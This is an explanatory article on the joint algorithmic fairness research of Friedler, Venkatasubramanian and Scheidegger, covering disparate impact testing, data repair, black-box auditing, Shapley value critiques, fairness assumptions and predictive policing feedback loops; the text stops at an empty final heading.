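# The collaboration of Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Carlos Scheidegger on algorithmic fairness

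## Who are the three researchers, and what did they work on together?

Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Carlos Scheidegger are computer scientists who published together on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to 2023. Researchers in this field study when decisions that software makes or guides, such as whom to hire or where to send police, are discriminatory and how to detect this. In their first paper, the three turned a doctrine from US employment law into a test that a computer can run. Their later papers covered how to audit models whose workings are secret, the assumptions behind definitions of fairness, and predictive policing. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian also served in the White House, where they worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding federal document from 2022.

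### Three careers

Two of the three researchers came from computational geometry, the study of algorithms for points, shapes and distances. None of them trained in fairness, which barely existed as a subject in computer science when they were students. The oldest computer science papers on discrimination that their first joint paper cites date from 2009.

Friedler wrote her doctoral thesis at the University of Maryland on geometric algorithms for objects in motion. According to her curriculum vitae (Friedler, 2025), she finished in 2010, spent two years as a software engineer at Google, and joined Haverford College in Pennsylvania in 2012, first as a visitor and then, from 2014, as an assistant professor. Haverford's roughly 1,470 students are all undergraduates, which affected who wrote the papers.

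Venkatasubramanian is the senior of the three by about a decade. He received his doctorate from Stanford in 1999 for work on geometric shape matching and drug design, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian* page. PeerJ's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian* profile lists his earlier studies at IIT Kanpur in India and his later work at AT&T Labs and then as a teacher at the University of Utah. From 2017 to 2021 he also sat on the board of the Utah branch of the ACLU, the civil liberties organization, according to his Brown University biography.

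Scheidegger came from data visualization. He grew up in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, and earned his doctorate at Utah in 2009. He studied at Utah's SCI Institute, whose profile *Carlos Scheidegger* describes a thesis on managing computational experiments, with software that records the steps a scientist takes to produce a picture of the data. He too went to AT&T Labs, and then to the University of Arizona.

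The project's web page at Haverford College, from about 2015, lists one member each at Haverford, Utah and Arizona. Scheidegger had studied at Utah, but he was affiliated with Arizona on the first joint paper.

Only Friedler still works where she did then. She became a full professor at Haverford in 2024 and is also a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Since August 2025 she has chaired the US Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. Venkatasubramanian moved to Brown University in 2021 and founded a center there for "technological responsibility, reimagination, and redesign". Brown named him Dean's Professor of Data Science and Computer Science from July 2026 (Brown University, *Peihan Miao, Chen Sun, And Suresh Venkatasubramanian Receive Named Professorships*,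 2026).

Scheidegger has left academia. By December 2022, the date of Posit's recorded conversation *Quarto with the Quarto team*, he was a software engineer working on Quarto, an open-source system for producing documents from text and code. Posit, the company behind Quarto, now lists him as a senior principal software engineer. The trio published their last joint paper in 2023, after he had left academia.

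### From a lunch to a Supreme Court case

Scheidegger got into fairness research by accident. He told the University of Arizona's *Faculty Spotlight* (2020) that he ran into a former professor, whom he did not name, at a conference and asked to come along to lunch. They talked about fairness and "ended up writing one of the early papers in the field".

The work also grew out of a legal case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) thank Mark Gould for pointing them to the case and credit it with leading them to this work. Duke Power had required high school diplomas and intelligence test scores of people it hired. Neither requirement mentioned race, but both correlated strongly with it, and the Court made the company stop using them. The decision led to the doctrine of disparate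 impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can count as discrimination because its outcomes differ markedly between groups. Disparate treatment, by contrast, is discrimination by intent or by explicit use of a person's group.

A court applying *Griggs* starts from the outcomes, and nobody has to prove what the employer was thinking. This appeals to computer scientists because they can count software's outcomes even though it has no intentions and its owner may refuse to reveal how it works.

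Take an employer with 200 applicants, 100 from a minority and 100 from the majority. The employer uses a classifier, meaning a program that sorts cases into categories, here "hire" and "reject", usually after learning from past examples. It hires 30 of the minority applicants and 50 of the majority. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for discrimination at work, has a rule of thumb for such cases, the 80% rule: it flags a practice when one group's selection rate is under four fifths of another's. Here the calculation is

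selection rate of the minority / selection rate of the majority = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

and the employer fails. Ten more minority hires would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.8.

An employer that fails the rule has not necessarily broken the law. Feldman and colleagues note that an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact as a business necessity, and the Supreme Court has resisted turning the doctrine into a rigid formula. The version of the rule that Feldman and colleagues use also does not account for statistical significance. Hiring three out of ten applicants from one group and five out of ten from the other gives the same 0.6, but that gap could easily be due to chance. With a hundred applicants in each group, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same hiring rates.

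A program that never sees race can still produce such a gap. Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts decisions. Suppose the employer deletes it from the data and the program hires everyone with a diploma, which 50 of the majority applicants and 30 of the minority applicants have. The diploma is then a proxy, a permitted piece of data that carries information about the protected attribute. Postcodes are the classic example, because lenders once refused service to whole neighborhoods as a way of refusing it to the people who lived there. Deleting the race column does little when other columns carry much of the same information. Feldman and colleagues based their test on how much of that information the other columns carry.

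### What others had already done

Others had worked on algorithmic fairness before the trio. In 2010, Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer published three variants of a standard classifier, all meant to be free of discrimination. Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini had examined the 80% rule as one of a larger family of measures. In 2014, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst analyzed what data mining meant for disparate impact law. Feldman and colleagues added a link between the legal rule and a quantity that machine-learning software can optimize.

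The most important predecessor, *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, proposed individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar decisions. Their version presupposes a measure of distance between any two people and limits how differently they may be treated according to how far apart they are. What counts as fair therefore depends on where that measure comes from. The 80% rule, by contrast, is a form of group fairness, which compares the selection rates or error rates of whole demographic groups rather than the treatment of particular pairs of applicants.

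The two can conflict, as the hiring example shows. If a diploma is the right measure of similarity for this job, the employer's program is fair to individuals, because it accepts everyone with a diploma and rejects everyone else. But it fails the 80% rule. The employer could pass by hiring ten more minority applicants, but those ten would have no diplomas, and 50 majority applicants without diplomas would still be rejected. Whether that wrongs the 50 depends on whether a diploma measures anything the job needs. That question can't be answered from the data, and the three researchers later wrote a paper about it.

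A form of this problem also arises in law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their disparate impact, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the majority. Feldman and colleagues call this a circularity that any repair of disparate impact has to address.

### Thirteen papers

Friedler's curriculum vitae lists 13 peer-reviewed papers by all three researchers, the first from 2015 (the published version of the 2014 paper) and the last from 2023. One of the 13 is an expanded journal version of another, so 12 is arguably the fairer count. Seven came out in 2018 and 2019. Besides the subjects already mentioned, the papers include a comparison of rival methods for making classifiers fair, one on stereotyping in the way data represents people, and two on the weaknesses of Shapley values, a technique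 from game theory that people use to explain which inputs drove a model's output.

Five of the papers have Haverford undergraduates among their authors. One was Michael Feldman, the first-named author of the 2014 paper, who wrote his senior thesis on preventing machine-learned discrimination. His position doesn't show who did what, because that paper lists its authors alphabetically. Friedler describes the author order across her publications as mostly alphabetical, or else with students first and faculty last. The bylines therefore don't show which of the three researchers had an idea or proved a theorem, and the 2014 paper is cited as "Feldman and colleagues" only by convention.

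Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, who both later went to Washington, also wrote three peer-reviewed papers without Scheidegger in these years, including one on how technical definitions of fairness leave out social context and one on unequal access to polling places in Florida and North Carolina. With the technology scholar danah boyd, they were the investigators on a $953,432 National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for work on algorithmic fairness from 2016 to 2020. Only one grant in Friedler's list names both Venkatasubramanian and Scheidegger, an NSF award of $995,908 that began in 2020, and both later left it.

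That award was for the trio's last line of work, on unequal access to information in social networks. The premise is that a person's position in a network such as LinkedIn can confer privilege, much as wealth or class does. In the University of Arizona interview, Scheidegger gave the example of a recommendation algorithm that steers recruiters towards people who are already well placed, which improves their position further. The 2023 paper is about narrowing such gaps by adding connections to the network.

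### The FAccT conference

Friedler also co-founded the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT, according to the profile *Sorelle Friedler* from Data & Society, a research institute where she has been a fellow. The conference was first held at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. In their announcement, the organizers said they expected more than 450 people, including lawyers, social scientists and policymakers, and traced the event back to a series of workshops on the same themes in machine learning (FAccT, 2018).

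The 2014 paper was first presented at one of those workshops that December, and Friedler helped organize the next three, from 2015 to 2017. She co-chaired the program committee for the 2018 conference, and DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists her and Christo Wilson as editors of the proceedings, which include the three researchers' paper on predictive policing. The conference was called "FAT*" until January 2020, when it was renamed FAccT, according to its by-laws (2023). Venkatasubramanian and Scheidegger published there, but their university and company biographies don't mention any role in founding it.

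## How can a decision system be tested for bias from the outside?

An outside auditor often has records of an employer's applicants but can't see the program that chose among them. In Feldman and colleagues' example, Alice runs the hiring program and keeps its workings secret, and Bob has to find out from the data alone whether it could have a disparate impact. He tries to guess each applicant's race from the other columns. If nobody can do this better than chance, those columns hold no usable proxy for race, and any program that relies on them will select both groups at the same rate.

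### Guessing the protected attribute

Bob needs a measure of how well he guesses, and the ordinary error rate would mislead him. If 90 of 100 applicants belong to the majority, he can guess "majority" every time and be wrong only 10% of the time, although he has learned nothing. Feldman and colleagues use the balanced error rate instead, which averages the error rates in the two groups:

balanced error rate = (share of the majority he takes for minority + share of the minority he takes for majority) / 2

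Guessing "majority" every time now gives (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

This connects to the 80% rule because a hiring decision can itself serve as a guess about race. The earlier employer hired 30 of 100 minority applicants and 50 of 100 majority applicants. If Bob guesses "majority" for everyone hired and "minority" for everyone rejected, he is wrong about 30% of the minority and 50% of the majority, so his balanced error rate is 0.40. His guesses would have been better if the gap in hiring had been wider.

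Let β be the minority's selection rate. A program fails the 80% rule when the majority's rate is above β / 0.8, or 1.25β. Bob's error is then below

(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

With β = 0.30, this threshold is 0.4625. Bob's error rate of 0.40 is below it, so the data fail the test. The proof also covers the converse. Someone who can guess race that well could hire exactly the people they guess are in the majority, which would break the rule.

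To certify a data set, Bob trains a classifier to guess race with the lowest balanced error rate he can get. The data pass if that error rate is above the threshold. Feldman and colleagues tried this on three data sets, each in its original form and in 20 altered versions. No version that passed gave a ratio far below 0.8, though a few gave ratios slightly below it.

The proof assumes that Bob uses the best possible classifier. A weak one could miss a pattern that Alice's program finds, so passing the test with it would not rule out bias.

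The test also weakens as β falls. At β = 0.04 the threshold is 0.495, so close to chance that Bob could hardly measure the difference. Feldman and colleagues point out that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants without hiring them, which lowers β.

The guarantee has a further gap because, unless the best error is exactly 0.5, it covers only classifiers that select at least the share β of the minority. Suppose Bob's best error is 0.47, so that the data pass at β = 0.30. A stricter program could still hire 5 of 100 minority applicants and 11 of 100 majority applicants, since its decisions give an error of (0.05 + 0.89) / 2 = 0.47. The ratio of its hiring rates is only 0.45. Feldman and colleagues therefore claim too much when they state the guarantee for every classifier, as does Friedler when she writes in her slides *Interpreting and Auditing Machine-Learning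 Algorithms* that if the error is high, "any trained model is non-discriminatory".

### The 80% rule and the law

The 0.8 threshold also comes from an enforcement agency's rule of thumb. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists have mistaken a small part of the law for the whole. A court can find disparate impact without a ratio below 0.8, and a ratio below 0.8 doesn't settle a case. The parties first have to agree on whom to compare. For women firefighters in Brooklyn, the comparison population could be that of Brooklyn or all of New York City, and some cases have failed because the population was too broad. Courts also give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the 80% rule.

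Feldman and colleagues also depart from the regulation by comparing a minority with the majority, whereas the regulation compares each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate. Suppose an employer hires 50% of the majority, 60% of one minority and 42% of another. The second minority passes under their definition, because its rate is 0.84 of the majority's, but fails under the regulation, because its rate is 0.70 of the first minority's.

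The proof doesn't depend on the number 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.9, the threshold becomes 1/2 − β/18. The objection has more force against the software that followed. Watkins and colleagues looked at seven fairness toolkits, and all except Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested an 80% threshold. Those with public download counts had at least 600,000 downloads between them. Aequitas also applied the threshold to other measures, such as false positive rates, and Audit-AI's documentation described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". A company that relied on one of the other six toolkits could easily conclude that a ratio of 0.81 made its model lawful.

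### Repairing the data

When data fail the test, Alice can ask for a repaired copy. The repair alters each column until it no longer reveals the protected attribute, while each person keeps their rank within their group. The repair makes sense only if the groups are really equal in whatever the column is supposed to measure.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the repair with invented SAT scores. Women have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The repair moves both groups to the same distribution, halfway between the originals, with a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, so nobody can infer a person's sex from a repaired score. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean (loosely the 95th percentile in the paper, though nearer the 98th), so both now get 475 + 2 × 75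 = 625.

The halfway distribution also minimizes the total change to the scores. Alice can choose a partial repair if she wants to preserve more of the original data. A half repair would give the woman 687.5 and the man 562.5.

To find how much this reduces accuracy, Feldman and colleagues measured utility, which is 1 minus the balanced error rate when a classifier predicts the real outcome.

| Data set | People | Prediction | Repaired for | Utility before | Utility after full repair |
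|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | Earns over $50,000 | Gender | about 74% | about 72% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Age (split at 25) | about 72% | about 50% |

The repair barely reduced accuracy on the Adult Income data, but on German Credit it left the classifier no better than random guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspect the data explain the difference, since other fairness methods showed the same decline on that dataset. They also note that losing some accuracy may be welcome if a classifier was accurate because it reproduced past discrimination.

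Later work gave a reason for caution about any single figure of this kind. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), which appeared at the FAccT conference in 2019, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues ran four fairness methods, including the repair, on five data sets. They randomly split each data set into training and test parts ten times. The fairness scores varied widely from one split to the next, which they believed nobody had reported before. For German Credit, Feldman and colleagues had described a single random split of 1,000 people. No method was both fairest and most accurate on every data set. One rival method seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy for sex on Adult Income, but its fairness score was so unstable that they hesitated to recommend it.

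Friedler and colleagues also found that many fairness measures rise and fall together. They advised researchers to report results over many splits of the data and to stop introducing measures that behave like existing ones.

Even when the repair works well, it raises a legal problem. Alice has to know each person's group to repair their score, and the same score then counts for more in one group than in the other. In the SAT example, a man with 500 ends up with 625, while a woman with 600 ends up with 512.5. She could reasonably complain of disparate treatment, as in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Feldman and colleagues don't resolve this problem, but they mention ranking people within a permitted category that correlates with race as a possible way around it. Texas does something similar when it admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the University of Texas. Such a rule doesn't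 use race, but it can't remove racial differences within a school.

### Auditing a model without opening it

Bob's test shows only what a program could do with the data. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2018) used the repair to measure what a particular program does with it, in *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence*, the journal version of a 2016 conference paper.

The usual way to audit a model for the influence of race is to scramble the race column and see whether the model's accuracy falls. This measures only direct influence, so it would miss a lender's model that ignores race but rejects people by postcode. Indirect influence is the effect a feature has through other features that carry information about it. To measure it, Adler and colleagues use the repair to obscure race in all the other columns, run the model on the altered records, and measure how much accuracy it loses.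 They don't retrain the model, so an auditor only needs to be able to submit records and see the outputs. The procedure works for any feature, whether or not it is legally protected.

They first tested the audit on artificial data with a known answer. The data had 6,000 rows in two classes, the first 3,000 rows and the last 3,000. Column A held the row number, B held twice the row number, and C held the negative of the row number. Two more columns held random values and a constant. The model was a decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no tests. It used a single test, on column A, and classified every row correctly. The table shows the tree's accuracy after each column's influence was removed, first by an existing direct method and then by the new audit.

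| Column | Direct audit | Indirect audit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Constant | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The direct method correctly shows that the tree never uses B or C. The indirect audit detects that both carry the same information as A.

Adler and colleagues then turned to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and that judges consult in sentencing. They used records the news organization ProPublica had collected on 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida. Because they couldn't run COMPAS and didn't know exactly which inputs it used, they trained their own models to imitate its low, medium and high scores from ten features, and audited those models.

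Obscuring race lowered a decision tree's accuracy by 0.24, from 0.63, but lowered that of a support vector machine, another common type of classifier, by only 0.06 from the same starting point. Both models imitated the same scores about equally well, so the fourfold difference comes from the choice of model, and neither number measures COMPAS itself.

A third imitation consisted of 69 readable rules, of which 36 named race. Adler and colleagues looked for versions of each rule that obscured race and worked nearly as well. At their strictest tolerance, only 18 rules still needed to name race, but race had some influence on 50 of the 69, often through other features. An auditor who counted only the rules that mention race would therefore have overestimated how many needed to name it and underestimated how many it influenced. Adler and colleagues present this as a demonstration and recommend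 the method for deciding what to investigate further.

### Proxies that work together

Both the repair and the audit alter one column at a time, and Adler and colleagues concede that this can leave some influence behind. Suppose men and women have the same distribution of scores on each of two tests, but women who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, while men who do well on one tend to do badly on the other. The repair would leave both columns unchanged, because neither reveals anyone's sex on its own. A classifier that uses both columns could still infer a good deal about a person's sex.

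The group published its own answer in 2019, in *Disentangling Influence* by Marx, Phillips and colleagues. They train a neural network to compress each record into a code that leaves out the feature under audit. A second network is trained to predict the feature from the code, while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. A third network rebuilds the record from the code and the feature. The auditor can then change only the feature, say from female to male, and the rebuilt record will change in every column that depends on it. The method works for individual decisions and whole populations, and for both images and tables.

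On Adult Income, the new method found that being married had a large influence, which the older audit had almost missed. Marx and colleagues suggest this is because the older audit detects only relationships between pairs of columns. But the networks also introduce errors. In a test on pictures of simple shapes, where the model's task was to recognize hearts, the new audit correctly identified shape as the only factor that mattered but understated its influence. The method also needs a new set of networks for each feature, so it is practical mainly when the auditor cares about a few features, such as race and sex.

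### The trouble with Shapley values

Marx and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much the model's output changed. A year later, Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and Scheidegger published an argument against relying on Shapley values.

In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Players join the team one at a time, in every possible order, and each receives the average amount by which their arrival raises the total. To explain a model's output, researchers treat the features as players and the output as the winnings. They then have to decide what the model would have predicted with only some of the features. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that both common ways of doing this cause problems.

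One method fills in the missing features with values that fit the known ones. This gives credit to proxies, as an audit for redlining should, but the credit depends on which columns the auditor counts. Suppose race adds 10 points to a score and acts independently of everything else. If the auditor also counts a column that matches race perfectly, race and that column get 5 points each. Two fairness audits of the same model can therefore give different results. Knowing which features cause which others could settle how to divide the credit, but the explanation would then depend on that knowledge too.

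The other approach is to fill in the missing features without regard to the known ones. A proxy that the model doesn't use then gets no credit. This approach also creates impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the model's output for them affects the explanation. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this with a model that discriminated against real people but not the invented ones, so its explanations looked fair.

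In 2021, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, gave an example in which a feature clearly matters and still gets a Shapley value of zero. A university admits applicants by gender and department alone. One department admits only men and the other only women. The model gives each applicant a score and admits those who score above zero:

score = g + d − 2gd

Here g is −1 for men and 1 for women, and d is 1 for the men's department and −1 for the women's. A woman who applies to the men's department scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the university rejects her. A man in her place would score 2 and get in. If gender joins first, it raises her expected score from 0 to 1. If it joins after department, it lowers the score from 1 to 0. The average is

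(1 − 1) / 2 = 0

and so the explanation gives her gender no weight in her rejection.

Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a second quantity, the Shapley residual, next to each Shapley value. The residual is zero when a feature contributes the same amount regardless of which other features are known, and it grows as the contribution depends more on those features. A large residual is a sign that the Shapley value alone may be misleading. The exact calculation covers every combination of features, so in practice it can handle at most 20 or 30 features. They had not yet tested whether seeing the residual helps people make better decisions.

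Others have since strengthened the case against Shapley values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that, for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, a feature that appears in no minimal rule explaining a decision can get a higher Shapley value than one that appears in such a rule.

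## When can data about people be taken at face value?

Repairing the SAT scores made sense only if men and women were equally able, and Alice could not tell from the scores whether they were. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue that virtually every fairness method depends on such an assumption, and that researchers seldom state it.

### Grit and the grit survey

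Their running example is college admissions. Suppose an admissions office wants students with potential and believes that grit, meaning perseverance toward a goal, is a sign of it. The office can't observe either quality, but it can survey applicants about their own grit and later look up the grades of those it admitted.

| | What the office cares about | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Features of applicants | Construct feature space: grit | Observed feature space: score on a grit survey |
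| Outcomes | Construct decision space: potential | Observed decision space: first-year grades |

A "space" here is a collection of people or outcomes with a distance between any two of them. The 2016 paper had a single space for decisions, which its authors split in two in the 2021 revision. The split matters because a program learns from past outcomes, such as grades, which may measure potential as poorly as the survey measures grit.

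Ordinary statistical methods can deal with measurement error that is random and affects all groups alike. Structural bias is error that shifts groups relative to one another. A survey that takes 10 points off one group's scores has a great deal of structural bias, but it would have none if it took 10 points off everybody's. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found verbal questions on the SAT worked differently for African-American students, so their scores may not measure their ability properly.

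### Two assumptions

Nobody can see the construct space, so anyone who designs a fair procedure has to assume something about it. One option is to assume "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG), meaning that the measurements preserve the true differences between people to within a small error. An office that feeds raw survey scores into a program makes this assumption, knowingly or not.

The other option is WAE ("we're all equal"), which assumes that groups are essentially the same in the construct space. Individuals may differ greatly in grit, but its distribution is about the same in each group. On a second reading, the groups do differ, but only because of circumstances such as the quality of the local school, and the office chooses to treat them as equal. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

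The two assumptions can both be true only when the groups look alike in the data. If the survey shows a 10-point gap between the groups, at least one assumption is wrong.

### Why one procedure can't serve both

In these papers, a fairness mechanism is a procedure that turns observed data into decisions under a fairness constraint. An individual fairness mechanism gives similar decisions to applicants with similar data. Under WYSIWYG, applicants with similar grit also get similar decisions, because the total error is at most the survey's error plus the procedure's. If the survey misstates the distance between any two applicants by at most 2 points and the procedure adds at most 1 more, two applicants whose grit differs by 3 points get ratings at most 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points apart.

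If the survey takes 10 points off one group's scores, an applicant from that group with a grit of 70 scores 60, while an applicant from outside it with the same grit scores 70. A procedure that follows the scores rates them 10 points apart. It cannot correct this error, because two applicants who really differed by 10 points could have produced the same scores.

Even under WYSIWYG, yes-or-no decisions can treat nearly identical people differently. With a cut-off of 65, an applicant with 65.1 gets in and one with 64.9 does not. Friedler and colleagues prove that any procedure that sorts people into separate categories will split some nearly identical pair, provided such pairs exist. Dwork and colleagues' version of individual fairness avoids this by comparing people's chances of each outcome, so the two applicants could have nearly equal chances of admission in a lottery.

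A group fairness mechanism gives groups similar decisions overall. Under WAE, the groups are also similar in the construct space, so the mechanism achieves what the three researchers call non-discrimination, which means that groups similar in that space receive similar decisions. The proof assumes nothing about the survey, so the result holds however biased the survey is.

Neither individual nor group fairness mechanisms treat both groups fairly when the groups differ and the survey exaggerates the difference. Suppose group A's average grit is 10 points above group B's, but the survey shows a gap of 20. An individual fairness mechanism preserves the 20-point gap, which gives group B worse decisions than its grit warrants. A group fairness mechanism removes the gap entirely, which does the same to group A. An office could correct for the exaggeration if it knew the true gap, but that is what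 the survey was supposed to measure.

Friedler and colleagues support the incompatibility with counterexamples of this kind but don't state it as a general theorem. Their summary that under structural bias "only group fairness mechanisms achieve non-discrimination" is also too strong, because their own counterexample shows that those mechanisms need WAE as well.

Under this framework, they class their own 2014 repair as a method that assumes WAE, and Dwork and colleagues' approach as one that assumes WYSIWYG.

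### The better-known impossibility theorem

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved another, more famous impossibility result in the same period, and Alexandra Chouldechova independently proved a similar one. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, traces the result to the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica had found that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants had received higher risk scores than white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups, a property statisticians call calibration.

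Both could be right. In an invented example, a tool gives every defendant either a high score, meaning a 60% chance of rearrest, or a low score, meaning a 10% chance. The scores are accurate in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrested | 40 | 20 |
| High score | 60, of whom 36 rearrested | 20, of whom 12 rearrested |
| Low score | 40, of whom 4 rearrested | 80, of whom 8 rearrested |
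| High scores among those not rearrested | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Low scores among those rearrested | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

A member of group A who is not rearrested is four times as likely to have a high score as a member of group B who also isn't. Under the theorem, a calibrated score cannot have equal rates of both kinds of error across the two groups unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same rate of rearrest. This applies to judges' predictions as well as software's.

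This theorem compares predictions with recorded outcomes, while the argument about grit concerns the gap between records and reality. In their 2021 revision, the three researchers say that the theorem holds only if one takes the recorded outcomes as true, and that its exception for equal rates is a form of WAE.

That is slightly imprecise, because the arithmetic holds for any set of outcomes, true or false, and the conflict would be just as real if the groups truly reoffended at different rates. Whether a conflict in the records also exists in reality depends on WYSIWYG. If 40 people in each group had reoffended and the police had caught only half of those in group B, the true rates would be equal, and a score based on actual offenses could in principle meet all three conditions. Raghavan also describes work by Blum and Stangl, who found that when the data are biased in certain ways, a fairness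 constraint can make decisions more accurate.

### Who decides which assumption is right?

Data can't show which assumption to choose, because WAE is a claim about something nobody can measure. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, add that neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. They propose a scale between the two, on which a share α of the observed gap is real. If 50% of one group and 30% of another appear qualified, and α is 0.5, a program may select the groups at rates up to 10 points apart. This is more realistic, but somebody still has to choose α, and data can't determine that either.

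Wrongly assuming WAE can make decisions less accurate. Yeom and Tschantz prove a limit on accuracy for programs that select both groups at equal rates. If 40% of one group and 20% of the other are truly qualified, such a program can be right at most 90% of the time, averaged over the groups. If the groups are equally qualified, as WAE assumes, equal rates don't limit accuracy.

WAE may not justify equal rates even when it holds. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) object that WAE does not distinguish equal innate potential from equal ability at the time of the decision. They imagine two groups whose children have the same innate risk of a severe disease, but one group lives in polluted neighborhoods because of discrimination, so more of its children develop it. A perfect prenatal test would recommend treatment more often for that group. Equalizing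 the treatment rates would mean leaving a sick child untreated or giving a healthy one a treatment with side effects, and nobody would benefit.

In Hertweck and colleagues' other example, rescue drones can save more people in a dense city than in its suburbs after a flood. One group mostly lives in the city and is ten times as likely to be rescued as the other. They argue that fairness calls for more equal chances here, even though no injustice caused the groups to live apart. They admit that this example is less robust, since fewer people would be rescued if the chances were equal.

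Both cases count against a moral rule that Hertweck and colleagues built from the framework, whereas the 2016 paper claims only a mathematical link between assumptions and mechanisms. But the disease example also counts against the second reading of WAE, on which an office ignores differences that people couldn't control. The children couldn't control the pollution, and ignoring its effects would harm them.

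In the 2021 revision, the three researchers say that experts in the field concerned and the people affected should choose which assumption to make, and that data scientists should listen to them. They also think some assumptions are less reasonable than others, and they reject WYSIWYG in criminal justice and education because social scientists have documented structural bias there. That evidence doesn't establish WAE, however, since a biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference. The researchers don't say who should prevail when the experts and the people affected disagree.

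### When the police produce the data

The results of an admissions survey don't depend on whom the college admits. Predictive policing data is harder to take at face value, because officers discover crime only where they go, and the software then uses what they found to direct where they go next. By 2017 about a third of large US police agencies used software for predictive analytics, according to a government-funded report cited in The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020).

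One of the best-known programs, PredPol, modeled crimes like earthquakes, so each crime temporarily raised the predicted risk of more crime nearby. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland, California. In their simulation, the program kept sending police back to the same neighborhoods, and its predictions moved away from the true crime rates. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues set out to prove why this happens.

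They model a city as an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded crimes in areas A and B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area of that color. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that color goes in. They assume, in the police's favor, that officers discover crime at exactly the true rate. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to equal its share of crime.

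If the two areas have the same crime rate, the system's long-run split of patrols is random rather than even. The odds depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each color, each area is equally likely to end up with any share of the patrols from 0 to 100%.

If the rates differ even slightly, one area ends up with everything. Let the chance of discovering a crime on a visit be 10% in A and 11% in B. Area A should get 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6%. Suppose the urn happens to have that share of red balls. The chance that the next new ball is red is

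(0.476 × 0.10) / (0.476 × 0.10 + 0.524 × 0.11) = 0.452

which is below 47.6%, so A's share tends to fall. The same happens at every other split, because A loses once for having less crime and again for having fewer visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to B.

The proof doesn't establish how long that takes. With rates this close, if a large urn starts with equal numbers of each color, B's count would have to grow about 31-billion-fold before A's share fell to a tenth. The drift is much faster when crime rates are further apart, or when a system stops using old records, as PredPol does.

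### The Oakland simulation

Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They took the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379, and started the urn with one ball per incident, colored by area. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. From public health surveys, Lum and Isaac had estimated actual drug use at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the top area should get 3.69 / 6.51 = 56.7% of the patrols. But when the urn was updated only with crimes that police discovered, the top area's share of patrols converged to 100% over 1,000 runs of 1,000 days.

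Police also learn of crimes from residents' reports, which can come from areas without a patrol. When reported and discovered crimes counted equally, the urn still settled on the wrong share, but the error was much smaller. For an urn that keeps all its balls, the paper's formula gives a share of 59.9%, about three points too high. "Runaway" is therefore a poor description of a system with plenty of accurate reports, though it fits one that learns from discovered crime alone.

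The team also tested PredPol's published algorithm, training it each day on the previous 180 days of records. Over 300 simulated years, its predictions varied widely from run to run and didn't settle on the correct share.

### Correcting the loop

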